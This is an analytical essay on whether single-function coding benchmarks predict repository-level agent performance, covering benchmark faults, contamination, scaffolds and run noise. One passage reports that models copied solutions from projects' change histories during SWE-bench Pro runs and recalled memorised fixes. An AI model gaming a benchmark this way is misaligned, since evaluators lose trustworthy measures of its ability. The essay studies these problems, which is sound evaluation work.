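A factor summarises scores and doesn't have to be a single thing inside the model. Krakauer draws this distinction for human intelligence, where researchers have argued for a century about whether one mental capacity causes the correlations between tests or many overlapping processes do. For language models, shared training data or model size could also make scores correlate.

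The difference matters little to someone buying a model but more to someone training one. Correlations between the scores of finished models can't show whether training on single functions alone would improve repository work, so JetBrains researchers ran training experiments.

### Predicting agents' scores from simpler tests

Some researchers have gone beyond correlations and tried to predict how well models will do as agents, meaning systems that use tools and act over many steps. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes an early attempt. The method condenses a model's scores on simple benchmarks into a few general measures, then uses weaker models to learn how those measures relate to agent scores. It accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on two collections of agent tasks, although all the models used to fit the relationship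 scored more than ten points lower. The tasks were varied and not specifically about software, and the test included only two held-out models.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, applied a similar idea to SWE-bench Verified. Their general measure was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They used a straight line to predict rating from release date, and an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark score from rating. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks, and agents with a simple scaffold would solve 54%. The top score Vals AI listed in September 2026 was 97%, so agents have passed the 87% level, but this score doesn't show whether they reached it by January.

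The gap between the two forecasts shows a limit on any prediction from simple tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' basic scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold for the same model. A HumanEval score doesn't depend on the scaffold, so no formula can predict both results from that score alone. Predicting a model's score on SWE-bench Verified therefore requires a fixed scaffold or a separate estimate of how much a better one would add. Predicting how models rank is easier if they all use the same scaffold.

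Song and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether cheap benchmarks can stand in for expensive ones. They gathered 14 models' results on 19 cheap benchmarks, including HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, and on four agent benchmarks, three of them from software engineering. Instead of using whole-benchmark scores, they picked individual questions whose results tracked the agent scores. Their method works as follows:

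1. Leave one model out.
2. Among the other models, measure how well success on each cheap question matches the ranking on the agent benchmark.
3. Select questions that match well, giving part of the budget to questions that also reflect the main patterns across all the cheap benchmarks.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the selected answers to the agent scores.
5. Use that sum to predict the model that was left out, then repeat for the next model.

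With only 100 questions, the method predicted scores across the four agent benchmarks with an average error under four percentage points and a Spearman correlation above 0.80. It ordered about 85% of model pairs correctly, so about 14 of the 91 possible pairs of the fourteen models would be in the wrong order.

The 19 benchmarks contain almost 60,000 questions, and with so few models, some questions will match the agent ranking by luck. There is no reason to expect those questions to work for a model left out of the fit, so good predictions for that model are evidence of more than luck. But the researchers also used held-out results to tune the fit's settings, which could make the errors look somewhat smaller than they would be for a new model.

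These results support a broad version of the general-ability view, in which tests that are easy to run can together rank agents fairly well. They are weaker evidence about single-function tests, because the pool also included tests of planning, tool use, debugging and finding relevant code in a repository. Rankings based on HumanEval scores alone could be much less accurate.

### A shared rise over time

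Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can make two tests correlate. If HumanEval scores and repository scores both rise every year for unrelated reasons, they will correlate strongly across models from several years, even if HumanEval scores don't predict which of this year's models is best at repository tasks.

Krakauer checked for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. The trend explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. With the trend removed, one component still explained 77% of the remaining variation, compared with 90% before, and all the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

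The same adjustment for ClassEval's ten models, which came out between February 2022 and June 2023, leaves Pearson's coefficient at 0.91. Release date explains little in that group because the newest models were not the best. WizardCoder and Instruct-StarCoder, for example, both came out after GPT-4.

Pimpale and colleagues found similar evidence. Across 38 models and six benchmarks, they predicted a model's score on one benchmark with a typical error of 6.8 points from the main component of its other scores, and 14.6 points from its release date. If scores were related only because models improve over time, the two errors should be about the same. However, none of the six was a coding benchmark.

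Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be weakening. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, one component explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks. Among seven models from the following six months, it explained 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, for instance by training models to reason at length or to write code.

Groups of seven are too small for firm conclusions. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to remove any real relationship, the first component still explained more than 58% of the variance in one shuffle out of 20. So 77% is evidence of a general factor in the later group, but the difference between the groups may not mean much. Desai and colleagues found the same overall pattern in two larger groups, 27 models from before October 2024 and 26 from after it.

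### Missing scores and chosen scores

Few models have both function scores and repository scores, which makes it hard to correlate the two. Krakauer collected results for 39 well-known models on 14 benchmarks and found scores for fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs. Only 21% of the models, or about eight, had a score on SWE-bench Verified, too few to include it in the main analysis. The general factor in that study is therefore based on benchmarks that had scores for most of the models, none of which tested repository work.

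Most of Krakauer's scores come from reports by the models' developers, who choose which results to publish. They may leave out a benchmark on which a model did badly, or report the best of several setups. It's hard to say whether this strengthens or weakens a correlation. Hiding uneven results makes models look more consistently good than they are, which would strengthen it. But if only strong results appear, the published scores cover a narrower range, which would weaken it.

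The best way to address both problems is for one group to run every model on every test. Desai and colleagues did this for language tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, so developers' choices are less likely to explain the study's 75% figure. Neither study compares function scores with SWE-bench scores.

### When nearly every model scores above 90%

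HumanEval can't do much to rank the leading models of 2026, even if function tests predicted repository work well in 2023. OpenAI's o1 solved all but about 12 of the 164 tasks, so later models can improve on its score only by solving some of those 12. o1 may have failed a few of them for reasons like an ambiguous description.

Chance differences also become large compared with real ones. Two models that score 92% and 95% are about five tasks apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, nearly as large as the 3-point gap.

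Range restriction weakens the prediction further. The standard deviation of HumanEval scores among ClassEval's models was 27 points, but it might be a tenth of that for a group of models that all score in the nineties. Even with no change in the underlying ability or in how HumanEval scores relate to class scores, the correlation would then fall from 0.91 to 0.21 by the formula given earlier. A buyer who picked the model with the higher HumanEval score would get the one with the higher class score in about 57% of pairs, little better than chance.

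In Krakauer's data, HumanEval correlated strongly with most of the other tests, but its correlation with MMLU-Pro was only 0.04. Krakauer takes this as a sign that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent, but a narrow range of HumanEval scores may explain it. MMLU-Pro is newer and early models never took it, so the models with both scores are mostly recent ones whose HumanEval scores are probably close together. Such a group would be expected to show a near-zero correlation even if a single ability drove both scores. Real independence also seems unlikely because MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench both had high loadings in Haznitrama and colleagues' study of 156 models.

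Saturation is a fault of a particular test, so supporters of the general-ability view can answer that a harder test would restore the prediction. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new contest problems and had one of the highest loadings in that study. These problems are still self-contained, so they keep most of what makes function tests easy to run. Pimpale and colleagues avoided the ceiling by using Elo ratings, which can keep rising as long as people prefer one model's answers to another's.

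Song and colleagues' approach suggests another option, because a few questions may still separate models even when the benchmark as a whole no longer does. But to find those questions, researchers need the agent scores of a good number of current models. So someone has to keep running the expensive benchmark on at least some models to check whether the cheap one still works.

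## The view that realistic benchmarks are too flawed to settle the question

A realistic benchmark can show how well single-function tests predict performance on larger tasks only if the benchmark itself is sound. Suppose a model does well on single-function tests but scores badly on SWE-bench Verified. The single-function tests may have been a poor guide, or SWE-bench Verified may have failed patches that worked. People who hold the third view think realistic benchmarks have so many faults that nobody can yet tell which explanation is right.

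Most of the argument is about SWE-bench Verified, the repository-level benchmark that developers have quoted most often when launching new models.

### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

Each task comes from a change that programmers made to a real project, and the hidden tests are the ones they wrote for that change. Such tests can depend on details that an equally good fix wouldn't share. One task is to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show type hints in the diagrams it draws. The programmers who made this change added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name. The name doesn't appear in the task description, so the tests crash if a patch solves the problem without a function of that name. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently across 64 attempts, and found overly narrow tests in 35.5% of them.

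Some issue descriptions leave out part of the work that the tests check. In the algebra library sympy, programmers fixed three bugs in one function with a single change. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI found this kind of mismatch in 18.8% of the 138 tasks.

Tests can also be too lenient. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, cite earlier work in which some patches passed the benchmark's tests but broke other parts of the project. This can happen because the benchmark runs only some of the project's test files. They give no rate for SWE-bench Verified. For its successor, SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers picked weak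 tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task to let users register without an email address. Both tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature.

Contamination is harder to measure. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Given only one task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix, including line numbers. All three models could do something similar for at least some tasks. But OpenAI published examples,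 not a count of such tasks, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned doesn't necessarily rely on it when working on the task.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of software. Nearly half (46%) come from Django, a framework for building websites, and Brand and Denain note that five projects supply over 80%. A model that improved by ten points only on Django would gain 4.6 points overall. Most tasks are small. The people who screened them estimated that an engineer who knew the project could do 39% in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, count 161 tasks that need changes to only one or two lines. So even a perfect correlation between HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified would reveal little about work that takes days or needs many new functions to fit together.

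The last fault is in the setup for running the tests. OpenAI's 2024 launch post, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, explains that the original SWE-bench was sometimes so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the model wrote. The screening didn't remove every such case. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, for example when a test needs internet access. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. This fault probably matters least, since leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

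### Why estimates of the error rate differ

In June 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, which they called relatively low. Eight months later OpenAI reported faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, and stopped using the benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is much closer to Brand and Denain's estimate.

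Brand and Denain also started from difficult tasks. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard at the time had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 to be faulty, a rate of 35%. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. Their estimate of 10% also assumes a similar rate among tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved.

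The table shows what each group's fault rate would give for each group's set of difficult tasks, as a share of all 500.

| Fault rate among difficult tasks | 85 difficult tasks | 138 difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (Brand and Denain) | 6.0% | 9.7% |
| 59.4% (OpenAI) | 10.1% | 16.4% |

The larger set and the higher fault rate each account for about half of the difference. The sets differ in size because the two groups used different cutoffs for including tasks. The higher rate is more surprising, because OpenAI's set includes tasks that o3 sometimes solved, and these should be less likely to be faulty than tasks nobody had solved. Brand and Denain also say they judged strictly, to get an upper bound. The most likely reason for the higher rate is that OpenAI checked each task more thoroughly. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked any problem that one of them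 reported, so OpenAI had more chances to notice a hidden requirement.

Both groups examined only tasks that models tend to fail. Tests that are too lenient make a task easier to pass, so most such tests probably belong to tasks that neither group examined. The true error rate could be higher than either estimate.

The faults don't seem to make the tasks impossible, at least for current models. The top score on Vals AI's leaderboard is 97%. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks with the original tests, that model failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty. It may have inferred the missing details from each project's conventions or memorised them in training. OpenAI favours the second explanation and concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model was exposed to in training. Checking this would require comparing scores on the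 faulty and the sound tasks, but Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI never published which tasks were which.

### How the scaffold changes a score

Other models' scores on SWE-bench Verified also depend heavily on the scaffold, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's does. Brand and Denain list GPT-4o at 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with the Agentless scaffold. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with Brand and Denain's own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless.

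A scaffold can also change how models rank. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same models ten times with each of two scaffolds. They had written one scaffold, nano-agent, themselves, so no model could have trained with it. DeepSWE-preview's developers had used the other, R2E-Gym, to train that model. The table gives average scores on SWE-bench Verified, in percent.

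| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 34.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 | 34.4 |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with nano-agent, but the two models are level with R2E-Gym. A function test that ranked Devstral-2 far above DeepSWE-preview would therefore appear to predict the nano-agent results very well and the R2E-Gym results not at all.

Public leaderboards can make this worse. SWE-bench's main leaderboard lists simple agents alongside systems that make several attempts and review them, so its developers keep a separate ranking, Bash Only, for comparing the models themselves. A researcher who correlated HumanEval scores with the main leaderboard would mistake differences between scaffolds for errors in HumanEval's predictions.

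Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to separate the two influences statistically. They used a method from exam research called item response theory, which gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In their version, the model and the scaffold each have an ability, and the two add up:

chance of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

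Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A total of zero gives a 50% chance. The study's values are 2.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, −0.71 for SWE-agent and 0.55 for another scaffold, OpenHands CodeAct 2.1. On a task of difficulty 2, the formula gives Claude a 33% chance with SWE-agent and 64% with OpenHands.

Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to public results from four benchmarks of agents. They then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, using pairs of model and scaffold that had not appeared together in the fitting data. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the formula gave the success a higher probability 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a prediction based only on how often other agents had solved each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, every model had run with one common scaffold. Model abilities calculated from those runs alone had a correlation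 of 0.974 with abilities calculated from all the runs. Part of this agreement is automatic, because all the runs included those with the common scaffold, and the average model had run with only about three scaffolds.

The estimates of scaffold ability are much less certain. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once in the data. When a scaffold has been run with only one model, nobody can tell whether it is good in general or just suits that model. If that model has also been run with no other scaffold, the data determine only the sum of the two abilities, and the split between them is close to arbitrary. Ge and colleagues noticed that scaffolds seen once with a strong model tended to get high ratings, which suggests that some of the model's ability was credited to the scaffold.

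Adding the abilities also assumes that a better scaffold helps every model. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym lowered Devstral-2's score by 29 points and raised DeepSWE-preview's by three. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption may stop holding as developers train more models with particular scaffolds. For now, running every model with the same scaffold is safer than correcting for the scaffold afterwards, although the choice of scaffold can still favour one model.

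### One attempt against many steps

On HumanEval, a model usually writes its function once and cannot run it. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a loop on a repository-level task. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again, often over dozens of tool calls. Researchers call the score in both cases pass@1, though the agent may have corrected several mistakes before submitting.

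Comparing the two scores therefore mixes the effect of the task's size with the effect of how the model works on it. If a model scores 90% on functions and 70% on repository tasks, the 20-point gap may understate how much harder the larger tasks are, because the model could check its work only on the repository tasks. But the loop can also lower a score. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the run. A programmer writing the same code by hand would not have had that problem.

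Ge and colleagues' ratings give a rough idea of how much the loop helps. The scaffold labelled RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), in which a search program picks files for the model to read, has by far the lowest rating of their 72, at −2.95. By their formula, a model with a 10% chance of solving a task with RAG would have a 51% chance with SWE-agent. This estimate has to come from models that people ran with both scaffolds, which were probably older ones, so the figure may be different today.

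To separate the effect of task size from that of working method, researchers would need to run the same models on functions with a feedback loop and on repository tasks without one. ClassEval avoids most of this problem. The models wrote both its classes and HumanEval's functions without running any code, so a difference in feedback can't explain the drop from functions to classes.

### How much scores vary between identical runs

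Repository-level tests are expensive, so most researchers run each task once. To test how reliable a single-run score is, Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Scores varied even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), which should give the same answer every time. Tiny differences in how computers round numbers can change an early word in the output, which may lead the agent to open a different file and end up with a different fix.

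*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development tasks, found a similar effect. In two identical runs at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one and failed in the other. Most of these changes cancel out in the total. On a 500-task benchmark, the same rate would mean about 57 changed results. If each were equally likely to go either way, the total would typically move by about eight tasks, or 1.5 percentage points.

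The number of runs needed to detect a real improvement rises quickly as the improvement gets smaller. A standard formula for comparing two systems is

runs per system ≈ 15.7 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect, both in points. The 15.7 comes from asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If s is 1.5, a two-point gain takes nine runs and a one-point gain takes 36. These match the figures that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes from an analysis of SWE-bench Verified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the spread differs between benchmarks and models, so researchers should measure it for their own set-up.

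Repeating the runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 500 tasks. For Devstral-2's 63.5%, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Because the variances add, this leaves about 1.8 points from the choice of tasks. That uncertainty matters less when two models attempt the same tasks, because a hard selection lowers both scores.

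This kind of noise barely lowers a correlation across very different models. Suppose HumanEval's correlation with models' true SWE-bench scores were 0.90. If those true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, adding 1.5 points of noise would leave the correlation at 0.90. If they had a standard deviation of three points, as a group of leading models might, it would fall to 0.80. So the noise makes function tests look somewhat less predictive among models with similar scores, but it can't make a good predictor look useless.

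### SWE-bench Pro and other replacements

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Deng and colleagues at the company Scale AI had released in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and its designers tried to correct most of the faults described above:

- To limit contamination, they chose public projects with copyleft licences, which place conditions on reuse that may deter AI companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from start-ups.
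- No project supplies more than about 100 tasks, and every task needs at least ten changed lines. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files.
- Each issue comes with a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect.
- Engineers built the environments by hand and ran the tests several times on the correct solution, discarding tasks with inconsistent results.

Models did much worse at first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the 731 public tasks, with 43.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nearly tied, at 42.7% and 41.8%. On the 276 tasks from private code, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 9.1% and GPT-5 to 15.7%. The private tasks may have been harder as well as unfamiliar, so the drop isn't necessarily due to memorization. Still, the two models clearly differed on private code after scoring about the same on public code.

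The top score on the new benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken, while engineers counted 249 broken tasks in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

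Even with added requirements, the descriptions and tests did not always agree. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The project had once confused "is not one of" with "is one of", and the benchmark's tests date from before the correction, so a model has to reproduce the bug to pass.

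SWE-bench Pro's protection against memorisation was also incomplete. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it included a warning with the model's SWE-bench Pro score that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation. Some models also found the answers during the test. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

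Artificial Analysis replaced it with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve that is unrelated to the DeepSWE-preview model. Epoch AI describes it as 113 newly written tasks set in 91 projects. The solutions never became part of those projects, so they are not in the public record. People wrote the tests specifically to check what the code does, and each system attempts every task four times. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's own comparison of DeepSWE with SWE-bench Pro, using 30 tasks from each. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, against 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in this result and used a language model to decide which solutions were correct, so the exact rates need independent confirmation.

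Carefully made tasks are expensive, so the cleaner benchmarks tend to be small. With 113 tasks, a score of 75% has a standard error of up to four points from the choice of tasks alone. The problem is greater for Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which uses private code from working companies but has only ten tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in September 2026 with 38.8%. Each system attempted every task eight times, but the standard error of that score could still be as high as 15 points if the model almost always solved some tasks and almost never solved the others.

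### What a flawed benchmark can still show

A benchmark with many bad tests can still rank models correctly. If Datacurve's error rates for SWE-bench Pro are right, its tests accept 76% of correct solutions and 8.5% of incorrect ones. A model that truly solves 80% of the tasks would then score 0.76 × 80 + 0.085 × 20 = 62.5%, and one that truly solves 60% would score 49.0%. Both scores are far too low to be used as estimates of how many tasks the models solve, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13.5. But the better model still scores higher, and this would be true of any two models as long as the tests make mistakes at the same rates for both.

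Contamination breaks that condition. If B had memorised the names that the tests expect, the tests might reject none of its correct solutions. B would then score 63.4% and overtake A without being any better at the work. Memorisation is therefore a more serious problem for rankings than bad tests are, and the lack of a published count for each model matters for the same reason.

The known faults can have only a limited effect on comparisons between models. Removing the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty from SWE-bench Verified could erase a lead of at most 82 tasks, or 16.4 points, and only if one model had passed all of them and the other none. A larger lead must come partly from sound tasks. Contamination of the sound tasks could still inflate that lead, but hardly enough to explain why GPT-3.5 ranks last of 74 models in Ge and colleagues' data while the leading models of early 2026 rank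 first.

Bjarnason and colleagues' runs also show that large gaps between models can exceed the variation between runs when the scaffold stays the same. With nano-agent at temperature 0, Devstral-2 averaged 63.8%, DeepSWE-preview 20.4% and Qwen3-32B 16.4%. Devstral-2 would have come first whichever runs were compared. The other two were much closer, with DeepSWE-preview's worst run at 18.2% and Qwen3-32B's best at 18.0%.

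Close rankings are far less reliable. When Artificial Analysis switched from SWE-bench Pro to DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 to 76 points on its combined index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73, although neither model had changed. If a function test had ranked one of these models above the other, the switch alone would have changed whether its prediction counted as correct.

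In another example, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores for six models on the old and new versions of a benchmark that grades code against project maintainers' criteria.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Rank on 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Rank on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 1 | 45.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 2 | 42.8 | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 3 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 4 | 28.6 | 3 |
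| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 5 | 26.3 | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 6 | 24.3 | 5 |

The top two kept their places, but SWE-2 fell from third to last. Spearman's coefficient between the versions is 0.66, even though the same company built both with a similar method. Only three points separated third place from last on the old version. No one could reasonably expect a function test to agree with either version much better than the versions agree with each other.

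## Does the difficulty come from joining several units?

Models may do worse on classes than on single functions because a class gives them more chances to make a mistake, or because the parts are hard to fit together. Even a faultless benchmark of classes would not show which explanation is right. If a class only adds more chances for mistakes, a model's single-function score and the number of methods could be enough to estimate its class score. But if fitting the parts together takes a separate skill, single-function tests don't measure it.

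### Multiplying the chances

The simplest model assumes that joining costs nothing. Each method is right with probability p, regardless of the others, and the class is right if all n of its methods are:

chance that the class is right = pⁿ

If errors in different methods were independent, a model that gets 90% of methods right would complete 66% of classes with four methods and 35% of classes with ten. If real models complete far fewer classes than this, the number of methods can't be the whole explanation.

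The table compares the formula with results from ClassEval, where the average class has 4.12 methods, and from ClassEval-Pro, where it has about 9.3. The table's figures are percentages.

| Model | Benchmark | Methods right | Classes right, by the formula | Classes right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ClassEval | 62.5 | 14 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | ClassEval | 52.5 | 7 | 27.0 |
| WizardCoder | ClassEval | 35.5 | 1 | 11.0 |
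| Qwen3-480B | ClassEval-Pro | 84.2 | 20 | 45.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | ClassEval-Pro | 83.0 | 18 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ClassEval-Pro | 80.5 | 13 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | ClassEval-Pro | 78.2 | 10 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | ClassEval-Pro | 61.3 | 1 | 27.9 |

Every model completed more than twice as many classes as the formula predicts. The main reason is probably that failures cluster in hard classes. Suppose each class has four methods, and GPT-4 gets each method right 95% of the time in 50 easy classes and 30% of the time in 50 hard ones. Its average over all methods would still be 62.5%. It would complete 81% of the easy classes and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, but applying the formula to the average gives only 15%. The 41% is close to GPT-4's real score, even though the methods in this invented example don't affect each other.

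Methods that depend on each other also tend to fail together. If the vending machine's coin method records the wrong balance, the purchase method may fail its tests too. That makes two failed methods but only one failed class. Dependence can therefore make the class score higher than expected from the method score.

Qwen3-480B gets 84.2% of methods right but only 45.6% of classes. With nine methods per class, a model that never made a coordination mistake could show a gap just as large, so the gap doesn't establish *ClassEval-Pro*'s conclusion that the model has trouble making methods work together. The gap doesn't rule out coordination mistakes either. The tests run each method inside the class that the model wrote, so a method that reads the wrong variable fails and lowers the method pass rate as well as the class pass rate.

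The formula might still predict class scores if its exponent were smaller. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and WizardCoder all scored as if a ClassEval class had about two independent methods instead of four. On ClassEval-Pro this number ranges from 2.6 for GPT-5.1 to 4.6 for Qwen3-480B, so researchers would have to remeasure it for each benchmark and perhaps for each model. How models rank is easier to predict. The five ClassEval-Pro models rank in the same order on methods as on classes, although some agreement is expected because a class score depends on the same methods.

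### Larger classes, written in five ways

The researchers built ClassEval-Pro's 300 tasks from classes in 206 GitHub projects created since January 2025, to reduce the chance that models had seen the code in training. They kept 383 classes that had at least five methods and needed only Python's standard library. A language model then merged these into new classes, for example by combining one that builds database queries with one that tracks a game player's inventory. The merged classes average almost 120 lines, compared with 46 in ClassEval.

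Each model wrote every class in five ways. Three come from ClassEval: the whole class at once (holistic), one method at a time (incremental), and each piece separately (compositional). The other two start by working out which methods rely on which. Bottom-up generation begins with the methods that others rely on, and top-down generation works in the reverse order. The table gives the percentage of classes that each model got right on the first attempt.

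| Model | Holistic | Incremental | Compositional | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6 | 37.9 | 13.5 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 45.1 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7 | 45.4 | 1.3 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5 | 38.3 | 7.5 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9 | 20.9 | 17.7 | 34.7 | 37.3 |

The compositional column is the closest thing here to an experiment on joining units, because the models and classes stay the same and only how much of the other methods the models are shown changes. The average fell from 41% to 12%. On Liang and colleagues' repaired version of ClassEval, which has smaller classes, the same change lowered the average of eight models from 47% to 35%. In one ClassEval-Pro failure, the class stored a session's identifier as `_session_id`, but a separately written method looked for `session_id`, so the program crashed.

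The methods have to agree with each other, and larger classes seem to require more agreement. But holistic scores are much higher, which suggests that models achieve much of this agreement when they can see their own code. Some of the drop comes from merging the pieces. One merged class, for example, crashed because a method used a library that the separately written imports omitted. Gemini's fall to 1.3% may have a similar cause, since only 8% of its individual methods passed, down from 80.5%.

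Generating methods bottom-up, in dependency order, raised GPT-5.1's score by 9.4 points, lowered Kimi-K2's by 13.6, and hardly changed the scores of the other three models. This suggests that keeping track of dependencies is not the main obstacle, because if it were, this order should have helped most of the models.

### What the failed classes got wrong

Three annotators classified 500 failed classes, 100 for each way of writing them. They chose classes in which at least some methods worked, and took them from the model that did best with each approach. The annotators assigned each failure to its most direct cause:

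- Logic errors (56.2%): the code runs but does the wrong thing.
- Dependency errors (38.0%): the code loses or changes a variable, method or library that it needs.
- Integration errors (2.6%): methods that look right alone don't work together.
- Syntax errors (0.6%) and other problems (2.6%).

The annotators' labels in *ClassEval-Pro* only partly support its conclusion that coordination between methods is the core bottleneck. In one logic error, a method treated an offline user as successfully logged in because it skipped a condition in the description. A model could make the same mistake in a standalone function. Some dependency errors are coordination failures, such as when the model added a required input to a method and broke the code that called it, but others, such as a forgotten import, are not.

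By these labels, coordination accounts for between 3% and 41% of the failures. Some logic errors may also involve shared data, which would raise the upper figure. The sample gives equal weight to all five ways of writing a class, including the compositional one that few people would use. For holistic generation alone, half the failures were logic errors and 44% were dependency errors.

### Problems with ClassEval-Pro

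Language models wrote most of the benchmark. One wrote the tests from the class skeleton, three others judged whether the tests matched the skeleton, and another wrote the reference solution. That last model could see the tests, so its success shows that they can be passed, but not that the description contains everything a program needs to pass them. Human experts checked the descriptions at the end, which should have caught some of the gaps. Still, the "logic errors" could include reasonable choices that the tests happened to reject. In one published example, a method failed because it raised the wrong type of error message for an unknown input.

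GPT-5.1's last place is also suspicious, because it scored 12.6 points below Qwen3-30B, a much smaller open model that uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time. About 30% of GPT-5.1's methods didn't earn even partial credit, compared with 12% of Qwen3-30B's. Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on the original ClassEval, where it ranked last until Liang and colleagues' repairs moved it to first. Cut-off or badly formatted answers could explain GPT-5.1's result better than a lack of skill.

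The researchers ran each model only once because of the cost, but they took five answers per task, so another run would probably give similar scores. The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. With 300 classes, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the scores don't separate the top three models.

### A second function that calls the first

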